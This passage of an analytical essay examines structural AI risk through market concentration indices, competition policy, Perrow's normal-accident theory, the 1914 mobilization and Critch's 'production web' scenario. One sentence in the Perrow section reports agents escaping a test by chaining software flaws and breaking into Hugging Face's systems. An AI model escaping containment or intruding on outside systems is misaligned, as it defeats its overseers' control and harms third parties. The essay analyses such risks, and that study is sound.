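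John Sutton studied costs that a firm cannot recover if it leaves the market, such as spending on research and advertising. Firms choose how much to spend on these, so an entry barrier may be a result of competition. Suppose customers spend a total of S on a product and N identical firms compete as in Cournot's model. In a simple version, each firm earns S/N² before paying a fixed cost of F to enter. If S is $100 billion and F is $1 billion, there is room for 10 firms. If S grows to $400 billion and F stays the same, there is room for 20. But if firms respond to the larger market by spending four times as much on research, so that F rises to $4 billion, there is still room for only 10 and the market stays as concentrated as before.

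Economists have largely stopped inferring market power directly from concentration. American agencies still presume that a merger is harmful if it pushes the index above 1,800 and adds more than 100 points, but the companies can rebut the presumption with other evidence. *Measuring Dynamic Competition in Digital Markets* (Aoki, 2026) proposes tracking several indicators for AI, including how easily firms enter and grow, whether customers switch, and who can obtain essential inputs.

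### The AI industry, layer by layer

Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, calculated the index for most of the markets on which AI depends, using data available in July 2026.

| Layer | Market | Largest share | HHI |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Chips** | Machines that print the most advanced chips | ASML, 100% | about 10,000 |
| **Chips** | Advanced packaging, which joins processors to memory | TSMC, 90% | 8,100 |
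| **Chips** | AI processors | One firm, 86% | at least 7,396 |
| **Chips** | High-bandwidth memory | One firm, about 57% | 4,174 |
| **Cloud computing** | Rented computing power and storage | Three firms, 63% together | 1,410 |
| **Frontier models** | Usage through OpenRouter | One firm, 19% | about 1,150 |
| **Applications** | Products built on the models | No comparable figure | No comparable figure |

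Akimitsu gives one seller's share of the AI processor market, 86%, but no concentration index. The index in the table is calculated from that share. Squaring 86 gives 7,396, and the other sellers' squared shares can only add to the total.

The chip industry is by far the most concentrated, and its barriers to entry are high. Nvidia, which leads the processor market, also controls CUDA, the software that many developers use to program its chips, so switching suppliers can mean rewriting code. Even so, two of Nvidia's largest customers, Google and Amazon, now compete with it by designing their own AI chips. But a new chip designer depends on TSMC for packaging and on ASML's machines. Competition officials from the G7 countries met in Paris on December 4, 2026, to discuss such inputs, according to the Autorité de la concurrence's *G7 French Presidency hosts Competition Summit regarding key inputs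 into Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

Cloud computing falls below the American threshold, but its index is based on revenue from all kinds of customers. A company that trains frontier models needs far more computing power than most providers could supply. The largest providers have also invested in the companies that rent from them. In a staff report, the FTC (2025) warned that these partnerships could make it harder for AI developers to switch providers and for other companies to obtain computing power.

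The index for frontier models is the least reliable. OpenRouter lets software developers choose among many companies' models, so its customers are unusually willing to switch. Its data leave out everyone who uses ChatGPT directly and every business that buys from a single AI company. Thomas (2026), in *Market Share Analysis for Closed-Weight and Open-Weight AI Models*, considers revenue, the amount of text processed, downloads and web traffic as alternatives, but finds that comparable data for the whole market are hard to get. The choice of measure matters because a free model that runs on a company's own computers may do a great deal of work without earning its developer anything.

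Grouping companies by country also changes the result. The index was about 490 when based on the number of frontier models each organization released in 2025. But Chinese organizations released 79 of the 164 models in the sample and American ones released 68, so the index by country was at least 4,000. An economist could call this market competitive, while someone applying Waltz's theory could see two dominant powers.

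Applications range from coding tools to medical software, and no single index would describe them all well. The main concern is that companies in other layers will favor their own products. In *AI Antitrust* (Bologa, 2026), Gail Slater, a former head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, gives the example of a dominant cloud provider that offers its own AI products better prices or easier access to computing power. Bologa also reports that the department is looking into Nvidia's $12.93 billion purchase of Hugging Face, where developers share open models. Regulators worry that Nvidia could steer the site's users toward its own chips. Hugging Face's market share would hardly explain the concern, since the company earns only about $150 million a year.

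### Whether the concentration will last

As their example of a structural economic harm, Zwetsloot and Dafoe suggested that AI might bring increasing returns to scale and so produce monopolies. Suppose training a model costs $10 billion and serving each user costs $5. One company with a billion users has an average cost of $15 per user. If two companies each train a model and split the users evenly, the average cost is $25. Economists call a market a natural monopoly when one firm can supply it more cheaply than several. In 2023, Jai Vipra and Anton Korinek argued that the most capable AI models tended toward natural monopoly for roughly this reason.

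User data could strengthen the tendency. *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* (2026) models a market in which a company with more users collects more data, which improves its AI and attracts still more users. If this effect is strong enough, the market tips toward monopoly even if nobody behaves anticompetitively. Such a monopoly would pass the one-agent test, because if the winner had made a mistake, another company would probably have taken its place. A monopoly built by buying rivals might fail, although an economist would call both markets equally concentrated.

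By 2026, no company had a monopoly on frontier models. One reason is that a lead in AI quickly becomes obsolete, so rivals get a new chance with each generation of models. Another is the spread of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Chinese open-weight models accounted for about 66 percent of the activity on OpenRouter in July 2026.

Prices have also fallen. Stanford's *AI Index Report 2025* found that the price of using a model about as good as GPT-3.5 dropped from $20 per million tokens (small pieces of text) in late 2022 to 7 cents in October 2024. Costs were falling too, which makes the price drop weaker evidence of competition. If a company's cost falls from $10 to $1 and its price from $12 to $3, customers pay a quarter of what they used to, but the markup rises from 17 to 67 percent of the price.

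Open models make it easier to enter the market for models, but they don't make chips easier to obtain. Ten civil society groups quoted by Bologa fear that Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face could replace European developers' dependence on a few models with dependence on one company's chips. Customers may also become tied to an open model. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows that a company that adapts a model for its own product gets better at adapting it over time. This makes it easier for the model's supplier to keep the company as a customer, unless those skills carry over to a competing model.

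*Who Wins AI?* (Gahntz, 2026) describes several ways the market could still develop, depending on how much money it takes to compete and whether customers treat models as interchangeable. If models are interchangeable but expensive to build, for instance, AI could come to resemble the oil industry, with a few huge companies selling much the same thing. This uncertainty seems justified for models. The evidence of durable concentration is much stronger for chips, where the leading firms depend on specialized factories, machines and software that would take years to copy. Sutton's argument is a reason for caution about models too, because if developers keep raising their spending as the market grows, there may never be room for many more of them.

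### Prices, political power and shared failures

Writers who call the concentration of AI a structural risk may mean any of three harms, which do not always occur together.

One harm of a concentrated market is that a dominant company can charge too much or shut out competitors. Athey and Scott Morton (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence, Competition, and Welfare*, study a country that imports AI from a supplier with market power. The supplier can charge for each use, which raises the price of whatever its customers make, and it can charge for access, which keeps some firms out of the market. If a government caps only one of these fees, the supplier can raise the other. Workers' real wages may fall when cheap AI replaces them, and fall again when the supplier raises its prices.

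Concentration can also put political power in few hands. Akimitsu cites the economist Luigi Zingales, who argued that market power gives a company both the money and the motive to influence government, which can then protect that market power. This harm can occur without high prices, because a company that gave its AI away could still have great influence over what people read and which laws passed. It can also occur without a monopoly, since six rivals can lobby for the same law.

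When many users depend on one system, they can also all suffer the same failure at once. Suppose 100 banks each use AI to detect fraud, and each system has a 1 percent chance of failing on a given day. Whether the banks use separate systems or share one, an average of one bank per day loses fraud detection. If the systems are separate and fail independently, the other banks can almost always carry on when one system fails. If all the banks share one system, they all lose fraud detection together on about one day in a hundred.

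The index can be low even when this danger is present. If the 100 banks bought from 20 software companies with equal shares, the index would be only 500, even if all 20 products relied on the same model. Different models can also make the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Elliot Kim and colleagues found that on one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. Adding more companies would therefore reduce the danger less than the example of separate systems suggests.

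The US order against Anthropic in June 2026 caused a small shared failure, because every customer lost the same two models at once, although they could still use others. *AI executives gather at G7 as Europeans seek checks on American dominance* (Chan, 2026) quotes a researcher in Brussels who thought the order showed how vulnerable other countries would be without access to advanced AI. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, said his country needed to "build out and diversify". With this kind of dependence, losing supply matters more than paying higher prices. Gallium, a metal used in some chips, is such a small part of their cost that even a large rise in its price would barely make them more expensive, but a manufacturer that could not get any would have to stop production. China makes about 99 percent of the world's primary gallium and banned exports to the United States in 2024.

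### Fewer firms and safer races

Most race models imply that fewer competitors would be more careful, whereas competition policy usually aims to have more of them. The conflict is exact in the contest that Dafoe used as a benchmark, in which n equal players waste (n − 1)/n of the prize. A market with n equal firms has an HHI of 10,000/n, so the share of the prize they waste is:

1 − HHI/10,000

If six equal AI companies merged into two equal ones, the index would rise from 1,667 to 5,000 and the waste would fall from 83 to 50 percent. Any merger that leaves equal firms reduces the waste by as much as it raises concentration, when the index is expressed as a percentage of its 10,000-point maximum.

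This does not make mergers a good safety policy. A monopolist has no rival to race, but its customers also can't switch to a competitor if its products are unsafe. Mergers between American companies would not remove their Chinese competitors either. The EU's antitrust chief thinks competition reduces AI risk, according to Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*. That could be true of faults that customers notice, such as unreliable answers, because they can switch to another company. It is less convincing for a catastrophe that would mostly hurt people who never bought the product.

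Companies could instead stay separate and agree to slow down. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive asked for permission under antitrust law for rivals to coordinate a slower pace. Days later, FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of AI companies that seek antitrust exemptions while lobbying for regulation (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) called the request a ruse. *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (Schnabel and Crane, 2026) supports a narrower bill to protect companies that work together on security risks.

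The main difficulty, as the legal scholar Herbert Hovenkamp explained in *Antitrust and AI's Threat to Humanity* (The Monopoly Problem, 2026), is that competitors who agree on how much to innovate will choose the amount that earns them the most, which is probably much less than would be best for everyone else. A slowdown that raises profits may also do little for safety. If the companies agreed to release new models less often but kept training them at full speed, customers would pay more for older products while the danger inside the laboratories kept growing.

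Hovenkamp prefers standard-setting bodies like those that write building codes. Their members can agree not to sell a product that fails a safety standard, and American courts usually accept such standards if they are reasonable. But companies can abuse these bodies too. Makers of steel pipes for electrical wiring once organized a vote against plastic pipes regardless of their merits, and plastic became common only after the standards body reversed its decision. AI companies that sell access to their models could similarly vote to declare open-weight models unsafe, so outside experts would need a real say in the decision. The standards would also have to cover models that companies are still training and testing.

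## Safety engineering: tight coupling and complexity mistaken for incentives

A company with no competitors could still have a catastrophic accident, because parts of its technology might interact in ways nobody foresaw. Charles Perrow, a sociologist at Yale, developed this idea after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 and set it out in *Normal Accidents* (1984). Safety engineers have argued over his two main concepts, complexity and coupling, ever since. Some writers on AI now include both in structural risk, alongside incentives.

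### Complexity and coupling

Interactive complexity means that the parts of a system can affect one another in ways its operators neither expect nor see. In a chemical plant, for example, engineers may use waste heat from one stage to warm another, so a fault in one stage can upset a distant part of the process. Perrow called simpler systems, such as assembly lines, linear. When a machine on an assembly line breaks, it holds up the next step, and everyone can see where the trouble is.

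In a line of 1,000 parts where each affects only the next, designers have 999 connections to check. If any part can affect any other, there are 499,500 pairs and about 41 billion groups of four, far too many to test.

In a tightly coupled system, the parts affect one another quickly, with little slack to stop a failure from spreading. Steps must follow a fixed order without delay, and operators have few substitutes for anything that breaks. A university is complex but loosely coupled. If a lecturer falls ill, a colleague can take over or the students can take the course next year.

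Perrow placed many kinds of system on a chart with these two dimensions.

| | Linear interactions | Complex interactions |
|---|---|---|
| **Tight coupling** | Dams, rail transport | Nuclear plants, chemical plants, aircraft |
| **Loose coupling** | Assembly lines, post offices | Universities, research firms |

Perrow argued that people should expect accidents in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. Every part of a system fails sometimes, and now and then two or more small failures will combine in a way that no designer anticipated. Complexity keeps the operators from understanding what is happening, and tight coupling leaves them no time to find out. He called these accidents "normal" because they are an inescapable feature of the system, even if they are rare. Most accidents are simpler failures of a single part that better maintenance would have prevented.

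### Three Mile Island

The accident began when the pumps supplying water to the plant's steam generators stopped. Backup pumps started, but closed valves blocked their water. Pressure in the reactor rose until a relief valve opened and then stuck open. A light in the control room suggested that the valve had closed, but it showed only that the valve had received the signal to close.

In *Accidents, Normal*, an encyclopedia article, Perrow writes that the operators could easily have handled any one of these four failures alone. Together, the failures produced misleading readings. The operators cut back the emergency cooling water, as they had been trained to do, which made things worse. They could not pause the process to think, because nuclear fuel keeps giving off heat after a reactor shuts down. More than half the core melted. Perrow thought all of it could have melted if a new arrival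 had not worked out the problem about two hours into the accident.

Three Mile Island may not fit Perrow's own definition of a "normal accident". *Getting to Catastrophe* (2012) reserves the term for cases where "everyone tries very hard to play safe". Perrow conceded that the company had not tried very hard to prevent accidents, but thought one would have happened eventually even if it had. He excluded the 2011 Fukushima disaster because the plant's owner had ignored warnings about earthquakes and tsunamis.

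*The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) offers an additional explanation of the Three Mile Island accident. Operators had become used to improvising workarounds for small faults, often without reporting them, so the people who could have acted on the information never received it. If that is right, better reporting could have reduced the danger without simplifying the reactor.

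### The reply from reliable organizations

Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts thought Perrow's expectation was well grounded but noticed that a few organizations run hazardous systems almost without error. They studied a Californian electricity grid, air traffic control and US Navy aircraft carriers. Researchers called these "high-reliability organizations" and attributed their records to habits such as looking for small problems, learning from them and letting the people with the most knowledge make urgent decisions. On a carrier, for example, even the lowest-ranking sailor can abort a landing.

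In *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (2009), Leveson, Dulac and colleagues criticized both sides. They argued that air traffic control is safe largely because its designers made it loosely coupled. Controllers divide the sky into sectors and keep planes far apart, which leaves time to correct a mistake. The high-reliability researchers had also studied aircraft carriers in peacetime, when a captain can cancel flights in bad weather with little consequence, and few companies can put safety first so easily.

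Leveson and her co-authors also objected that Perrow's chart classifies whole industries, although engineers can design the same kind of plant with tighter or looser coupling. Perrow placed nuclear weapons in the most dangerous part of the chart, yet none had detonated accidentally in more than 60 years. He had admitted that he might have inferred the coupling of some systems partly from how often they had accidents, which would make his argument circular.

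These criticisms weaken the claim that accidents are inevitable in certain industries, but not the idea that complexity and coupling make accidents more likely, which Leveson and colleagues accept. They also agree with Perrow that backups are less useful than they seem. Suppose a part and its backup each have a 1 percent chance of failing. If they fail independently, both will fail about once in 10,000 times. If there is also a 0.1 percent chance that a single event disables both, they will both fail about 11 times in 10,000. Before the space shuttle Challenger broke apart in 1986, managers had relied on a backup seal in its booster rocket, but the failure of the first seal caused the second to fail.

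### Accidents without rivalry

Perrow's concepts describe how the parts of a system are connected, not what anyone stands to gain. He wrote that the purest kind of system accident happens without pressure to produce more or a serious mistake by designers, managers or operators. Waltz's structure requires several states under anarchy, and a payoff table requires players with something to win or lose, but Perrow's theory could apply to an isolated reactor whose owner cared only about safety.

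Normal accidents can still pass Zwetsloot and Dafoe's one-agent test. A different operator at Three Mile Island, with the same training and instruments, would probably have made the same mistake. The test therefore does not distinguish harm caused by coupling from harm caused by incentives. Telling them apart requires knowing why a replacement would have acted the same way. A simpler system or better instruments would help an operator who can't see what is happening, but an engineer who sees the danger and expects to lose her job for mentioning it needs different incentives.

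Tight coupling and competitive incentives often occur together, because slack costs money. Wider gaps between planes mean fewer landings, and a second safety review delays a product. Perrow reports that Canadian reactors are reputedly safer than American ones but far less efficient. American utilities scaled up a small naval design to produce cheaper electricity. Competition gives a firm a reason to remove slack, and the firm may save money for years before an accident exposes the danger.

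After the Great Depression, American law separated commercial banking from investment banking, which limited how far trouble in one could spread to the other. In 1999, Congress allowed the same firm to do both. Perrow thought that tight coupling helped failures spread during the 2008 financial crisis, but he did not consider the crisis a normal accident, because many people had seen it coming. Firms ignored the warnings while they were making so much money.

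Barkett and colleagues see similar pressure in AI companies. They argue that employees who want to delay a release now have to show that it is dangerous, when those who want to proceed should have to show that it is safe. NASA's engineers faced the same reversal before the Challenger launch. The comparison explains how a careful organization can drift toward disaster, but it can't show how often this happens, because all the paper's historical cases ended in disaster.

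### The railways of 1914

Zwetsloot and Dafoe's example of the First World War combines coupling, incentives and international rivalry. The historian A. J. P. Taylor put the idea most strongly in *War by Timetable* (1969), writing that the war was "imposed on the statesmen of Europe by railway timetables".

The timetables were tightly coupled. Ham, citing figures from the historian David Stevenson, reports in *War by train timetable* that France alone needed 10,000 trains to mobilize. Each train had to clear the line for the next, so officers could not easily stop or redirect them. On August 1, 1914, Kaiser Wilhelm II asked his chief of staff, Helmuth von Moltke, to send the whole German army east against Russia instead of west against France. Moltke said this was impossible. But the railways were not interactively complex, and the trains ran largely as planned. No combination of small faults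 started the war, so it was not a normal accident.

Each side feared that the enemy's trains would reach the border before its own, which gave it an incentive to mobilize first. How much this incentive mattered depended on both what an army could achieve with a head start and how rigid its timetable was. Waltz's account of great powers under anarchy covers the rivalry itself. The Netherlands and Switzerland also mobilized around the start of August, but both stayed out of the war.

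| Part of the explanation | Kind of cause | What might have changed it |
|---|---|---|
| **Timetables that officers could not easily stop or redirect** | Tight coupling | Alternative plans with built-in halts |
| **An advantage for whoever mobilized first** | Incentive | Stronger border defenses |
| **Rival great powers with no authority above them** | Structure in Waltz's sense | A common authority |

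These causes also strengthened one another. An army could not speed up its timetable in a crisis, so one that started two days late could not make up the delay. Tight coupling therefore increased the reward for starting first.

Historians now generally give the timetables a smaller role than Taylor did. Marc Trachtenberg argued in *The Meaning of Mobilization in 1914* (1990) that political leaders understood what mobilization would mean and did not simply lose control. Tsar Nicholas II canceled Russia's general mobilization on the evening of July 29 and ordered it again the next day, so he was still making decisions. Moltke lacked an alternative partly because the German general staff had chosen in 1913 to stop updating its separate plan for an eastern campaign.

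Historians have not settled on an explanation of the First World War. The National Interest's *The Great War* treats inflexible timetables as part of an older view that the war was an accident, and calls the historian Barbara Tuchman's popular version of that view mistaken. In *The Historiography of the Origins of the First World War*, Mulligan (2016) describes a century in which the emphasis shifted between long-term causes and the decisions of July 1914, and no consensus lasted long. An essay for H-Diplo/ISSF, a forum for diplomatic historians, also notes that disinterested scholars still disagree.

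The timetables mattered most in Germany, where the war plan required an attack through Belgium within days of mobilizing. They left little time for diplomacy once leaders had decided to act, but they explain much less about why the leaders decided as they did.

### Perrow's ideas in writing about AI

Several writers have applied research on accidents to AI without calling the result structural risk. Dietterich (2018), in *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations*, argues that in dangerous uses, an AI system and the people who run it must together work as a high-reliability organization. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) discusses both Perrow and research on high-reliability organizations. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) argues that adding AI components makes a system harder to understand and therefore makes normal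 accidents more likely. It also describes a trade-off in which decentralizing a system loosens its coupling but makes it more complex, while centralizing it does the reverse.

Unlike a reactor, an AI agent can also search for flaws that work together, which makes a rare combination much more likely and Perrow's theory more worrying. At Three Mile Island, small failures coincided by bad luck. Barkett and colleagues cite a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI agents escaped from a test by exploiting several software flaws in sequence, then broke into Hugging Face's systems.

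Kyle Kilian, of the Transformative Futures Institute, at first distinguished accidents from structural risk. In a 2022 article for HSToday, a website about homeland security, Kilian and a co-author warned about AI in "tightly coupled critical systems". But they classified the Flash Crash of 2010, when American share prices plunged within minutes amid automated trading, as an accident, and used "structural risks" for AI's effects on society and on relations between states.

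*Beyond Accidents and Misuse* (Kilian, 2024) defines structural risk more broadly, to cover chains of events, incentives and imbalances of power. It draws on the study of complex systems and divides structural risk into three categories. In the first, existing social conditions cause the danger, as when competition leads a company to release an untested model. In the second, the danger starts with the AI system, as when better sensors undermine nuclear deterrence. The third consists of feedback loops. For example, governments that fear falling behind invest in AI, which intensifies competition between companies, whose progress then alarms other governments.

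Kilian represents such processes in a diagram whose arrows show what increases or reduces what. The diagram helps find loops that a list of separate risks would miss. But its arrows do not distinguish effects that nobody chose, as when a failed power station overloads the next one, from effects that somebody chose, as when one government spends more in response to another's spending.

The same problem affects Kilian's proposed index of structural risk, which would combine measures of how widely AI has spread, how far companies and armies have integrated it, how good AI policy is and how much people depend on AI. A country's score could rise because its hospitals all rely on AI or because its government has abandoned an agreement. A policymaker could not tell from the total whether to buy backup equipment or return to negotiations.

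Toby Pilditch, also of the Transformative Futures Institute, combines the meanings in a more specific case. Pilditch (2024), in *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap*, considers organizations that ask language models for help with hard forecasts, such as the future of a foreign government. The trap develops through seven connected problems:

- Forecasters get little clear feedback, so they do not notice errors.
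- They begin to trust the model.
- Their organization lets its own forecasting skills decline.
- New models sound more convincing without necessarily becoming more accurate.
- Other organizations adopt them for fear of falling behind.
- Many organizations then make similar decisions.
- A mistake in one area causes damage in others, which makes the future still harder to forecast.

Only some of these steps depend on incentives, such as the fear of falling behind or the wish to save money on human forecasters. Poor feedback is a feature of the problem itself, and relying on shared models risks similar decisions whatever the users' motives. Even a government without rivals could trust a model too much and lose the skill to check it. The trap Pilditch describes can therefore arise without competition, although competition can make it worse.

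Pilditch questioned the accuracy of language models in 2024, and models have improved greatly since then, which weakens one premise of the argument. But better models could still make the trap harder to notice, because people have less reason to check a system that is usually right.

The term "systemic risk" adds to the confusion. In finance, it usually means the risk that one institution's failure will spread to others, which is close to Perrow's tight coupling. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses it for risks from the widespread deployment of AI. The EU's AI Act uses it for large-scale harms from the most capable general-purpose models, which could include harm from a single model. Kilian uses "systemic" and "structural" almost interchangeably. None of these uses requires a bad incentive, so calling a risk systemic does not indicate whether changing incentives would reduce it.

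### What a combined concept gains and loses

The events of 1914 and 2008 are good reasons to study coupling and incentives together. Competition can lead people to remove slack, and a lack of slack can make it more valuable to act first. Rivalry helps explain why owners keep making their technology more fragile, but understanding how quickly a small failure could spread also requires studying the technology itself.

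The two processes can follow the same mathematics. Suppose each computer that fails causes an average of 1.2 others to fail, and each dollar that one company spends on faster AI leads its rival to spend $1.20. Both processes grow by 20 percent a round and are about six times as large after ten rounds. Both stop growing if the multiplier falls below one.

But different measures reduce the two multipliers. Spare computers can absorb the work of those that fail, so fewer others become overloaded. They do not change a company's fear of losing to its rival, and they may make the company more willing to take risks, which Leveson and colleagues note is often an effect of backups. An agreement between the companies could end the spending race, but it would not repair a badly designed network.

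Kilian recommends measures of both kinds, including backups, off switches, planned pauses in AI development and international norms. That is sensible if both causes are present, but if all these measures are called responses to structural risk, people can easily adopt the easier ones and assume they address the whole problem. Suppose a law required AI agents to wait an hour before changing software that a power grid depends on. Engineers would have time to catch a mistake before it spread, but the companies that built the agents would still have the same reasons to release the next model early, and a grid operator that lost business because of the delay would have a reason to lobby against the law.

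The Flash Crash shows how well a buffer can work within these limits. American regulators found that prices in an important futures market stopped falling after an automatic pause of only five seconds. The pause interrupted the chain of trades but did not reduce what a firm could earn by trading a fraction of a second faster than its competitors.

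## Whether a structural claim explains outcomes or choices

A structural explanation can concern an outcome, such as the Flash Crash or a war, or a choice, such as a firm's decision to sell or a government's decision to mobilize. Theorists disagree about whether structure can explain both, and good evidence for one kind of claim may be useless for the other.

### Systems and states

Waltz confined his theory to outcomes. He wrote in 1996 that a theory of international politics explains why states in similar positions act similarly despite their internal differences, whereas a theory of foreign policy would have to explain why they act differently. He thought students of politics should keep the two separate, as economists do with theories of markets and firms. His theory therefore leads one to expect that some states will combine against a country that grows too strong, but not that Britain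 will join them in a particular year. He allowed that structure can explain a state's choice when outside pressure outweighs everything inside the state, but he thought this seldom happens.

Waltz was answering the political scientist Colin Elman, who argued in *Horses for Courses* (1996) that neorealist theories can also predict foreign policy. If anarchy makes states balance against a rising power, it should make Britain do so, and a scholar can check whether Britain did. Elman accepted that some of these predictions would be wrong, as long as the errors did not become too numerous. Waltz made such predictions himself, such as when he forecast in 1993 that Germany and Japan would become great powers.

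Elman described several ways scholars had tried to derive such predictions from the theory. Stephen Walt, for example, predicted alliances from the threats states face, not from power alone. Others added a few facts about domestic politics. Waltz replied that threats and motives are facts about particular states, so adding them creates a different theory. He also said that no realist would leave out domestic politics when explaining a particular decision. This concedes a good deal to Elman. Both men expected structure to explain part of a choice, but they disagreed about whether structure alone gives a prediction worth testing.

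Neoclassical realists took a middle position. Rose (1998), in *Neoclassical Realism and Theories of Foreign Policy*, named the school and summarized its view that a country's power sets the broad limits of its foreign policy, but no perfect "transmission belt" connects power to what the country does. Leaders act on their own perceptions of power, and they cannot always get the money and soldiers they want from their societies. Rose cites Thomas Christensen's argument that the Truman administration moved toward active containment of the Soviet Union after it suddenly realized in 1947 how far Britain had declined. The timing of the American response therefore depended on when leaders noticed the shift in power, as well as on the shift itself.

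On this view, structure limits the available choices but doesn't determine which one is made. Competition might rule out a five-year halt for an AI company that depends on investors, yet leave it free to test a new model for two months or for four. Neoclassical realists have since tried to explain more. In his introduction to a later forum on the school, Meibauer describes contributions that cover international politics as well as foreign policy.

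### Reckless states

Waltz did not assume that states act rationally, and he expected many of them to behave foolishly and suffer for it. In *Reckless States and Realism*, Mearsheimer (2009) doubted that a theory unable to predict great powers' choices could reliably predict the outcomes of international politics, because those choices largely produce the outcomes. For instance, the other great powers let Prussia win three wars between 1862 and 1870 and transform the balance of power in Europe. In the 1930s, they failed to balance effectively against Germany, which later came close to defeating the Soviet Union.

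Mearsheimer also used Waltz's low opinion of conquest to argue against him. If Germany's attempts to dominate Europe were foolish, then a shrewder leader in Berlin would presumably have kept the peace in 1914 and 1939. The main cause of the world wars would then be German domestic politics or deluded leaders, not the number of great powers. The wars would also fail Zwetsloot and Dafoe's one-agent test, since changing one government would have changed the result.

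Waltz's position is easier to defend when there are many actors. Suppose ten states could resist an aggressor, each independently has a 60 percent chance of doing so, and any three would be enough to stop it. A forecast that a particular state will resist is wrong four times in ten, but the chance that at least three resist is about 99 percent. If only two states could resist and both were needed, the chance of stopping the aggressor would be 36 percent. Individual mistakes cancel out among many actors, but not among a few great powers or AI companies. They also cancel out less if all the actors make the same mistake at once.

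Mearsheimer's last objection is that a careful government has reason to seek more power than Waltz would advise if it may one day face a reckless rival and cannot count on its allies to be sensible. It might even start a preventive war. Any AI company that thinks itself more careful than its competitors can use a similar argument to justify going faster to stay ahead of them. The danger then comes partly from what the other companies are like. Waltz would assign that to the unit level, although it puts pressure on every careful company in the industry.

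### Two claims in the Lawfare article

Zwetsloot and Dafoe made claims of both kinds. They described an outcome when they wrote that a risk may stay about the same if one agent behaves differently, and a choice when they wrote that better sensors could make even a defensively minded state feel pressure to strike first. Either kind of claim can be true without the other. At Uber, for example, competition may have led the engineers to turn off the emergency brake, even if another team under the same pressure would have left it on.

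A claim about a choice requires evidence of how someone made it. Emails and minutes may show whether the decision-makers noticed the pressure, and a comparison with similar people under less pressure may show whether it affected the decision. The decision-makers' own explanations are weaker evidence, because an executive who blames competitors for a rushed release is also excusing it.

A claim about an outcome instead requires comparing cases in which different people occupied the same position and got much the same result, preferably along with cases in which the situation changed and the result changed with it. The researcher needs to know little about what those people were thinking.

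An outcome can persist even when nobody responds to the pressure. Suppose an industry begins with 50 careful companies and 50 hasty ones, all the same size, and none of them changes how it operates. The hasty companies grow by 50 percent a year and the careful ones by 20 percent. After ten years, the hasty companies do 90 percent of the business. The industry has become much less careful, although no manager has shortened a safety test because of competition. This is selection, one of the two mechanisms that Waltz took from markets. Training managers to be more careful would achieve little here unless careful companies could also grow about as fast as hasty ones.

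The speed of selection depends on how much caution slows a company's growth. If the hasty companies grew by 20.1 percent a year instead of 50, they would have only 50.2 percent of the business after ten years. Selection also needs time and enough companies for some to lose out. Among a handful of well-funded AI companies over a few years, pressure that managers notice and act on probably matters more than selection.

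### Processes that do not depend on who takes part

Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, made the clearest outcome claim about AI in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021). A robust agent-agnostic process tends to run its course whoever carries out each step. Critch's example is a group walking to a restaurant. The process is robust because if one person wanders off, the others keep going and that person catches up. It is agent-agnostic because different people can lead or follow at different moments. Critch adds that persuading the whole group to eat elsewhere is sometimes easier than persuading one member to leave the group.

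His main AI scenario is the "production web". Companies adopt software that does most of a manager's job, and those that refuse fall behind. The automated companies increasingly trade with one another, and over time they run mines, factories and construction firms without human workers. People enjoy cheap goods for a while, but governments lose track of what the companies are doing. Eventually the companies use up or destroy things that people need and machines do not, such as drinking water and farmland, and humanity dies out.

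Critch then retells the story with the events changed. In one version, software replaces engineers before it replaces managers. In another, banks automate to keep up with the companies, whereas in the original the companies stopped using banks. Countries that regulate strictly either relax their rules or lose influence. Every version ends the same way because competitive pressure acts as what Critch calls a control loop, rewarding faster production regardless of which company or machine provides it.

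Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who contributed to the idea, wrote in a comment (as tkgilbert) that such processes are easier to understand through roles, like producer and consumer, than through particular firms. An analyst would ask whether the market has monopolies, unions or captured regulators before asking what any one company intends. This resembles Waltz's approach, though Waltz would not have counted unions or regulators as part of the structure of international politics.

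Critch thinks it is necessary both to give every AI system a strong preference against harming people, which is the ordinary approach focused on agents, and to reduce the pressure to produce, which is the agent-agnostic approach focused on the process. He describes Zwetsloot and Dafoe's structural risk as fairly agent-agnostic but thinks they paid little attention to the loops that keep a dangerous process going. The criticism is fair, because their avalanche comparison explains why many different people could trigger a disaster but not what would restore the danger after someone had reduced it.

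Critch assumed the same competitive pressure in each version of the story, however, so rearranging its steps does not test the claim. The scenario also leaves a gap, because AI systems that did what the companies' owners wanted would presumably warn them before the water ran out. A defender can answer that boards would stop reviewing their systems' decisions because reviews slow a company down. That is plausible for some decisions, but its importance depends on how much a company loses by continuing to look after people. If the loss is tiny, selection against such companies would be as slow as in the case of 20 and 20.1 percent growth. If ignoring human interests brings a large advantage early on, there may be little time to notice the mistake.

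### Removing one developer

Zwetsloot and Dafoe's test is how much the risk would fall if one agent acted differently. This depends partly on how many agents there are. Suppose each of ten AI developers independently has a 1 percent chance of causing a disaster this year. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 9.6 percent. If one developer stops work, the chance falls to about 8.6 percent, so roughly nine-tenths of the risk remains. If there were only two developers, the same decision would cut the risk from about 2 percent to 1 percent.

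The danger therefore looks structural with ten developers and much less so with two. But in both cases each developer acts independently, without a race or pressure from the others. The only difference is the number of separate hazards.

Now suppose that when one developer stops, the others take over its customers, engineers, computers and share of the risk. If there were ten developers at first, each of the remaining nine then has a 1.11 percent chance of causing a disaster, and if there were two, the remaining one has a 2 percent chance.

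| | Everyone continues | One stops and nobody replaces it | One stops and rivals take over its work |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Ten developers** | 9.6% | 8.6% | 9.6% |
| **Two developers** | 2.0% | 1.0% | 2.0% |

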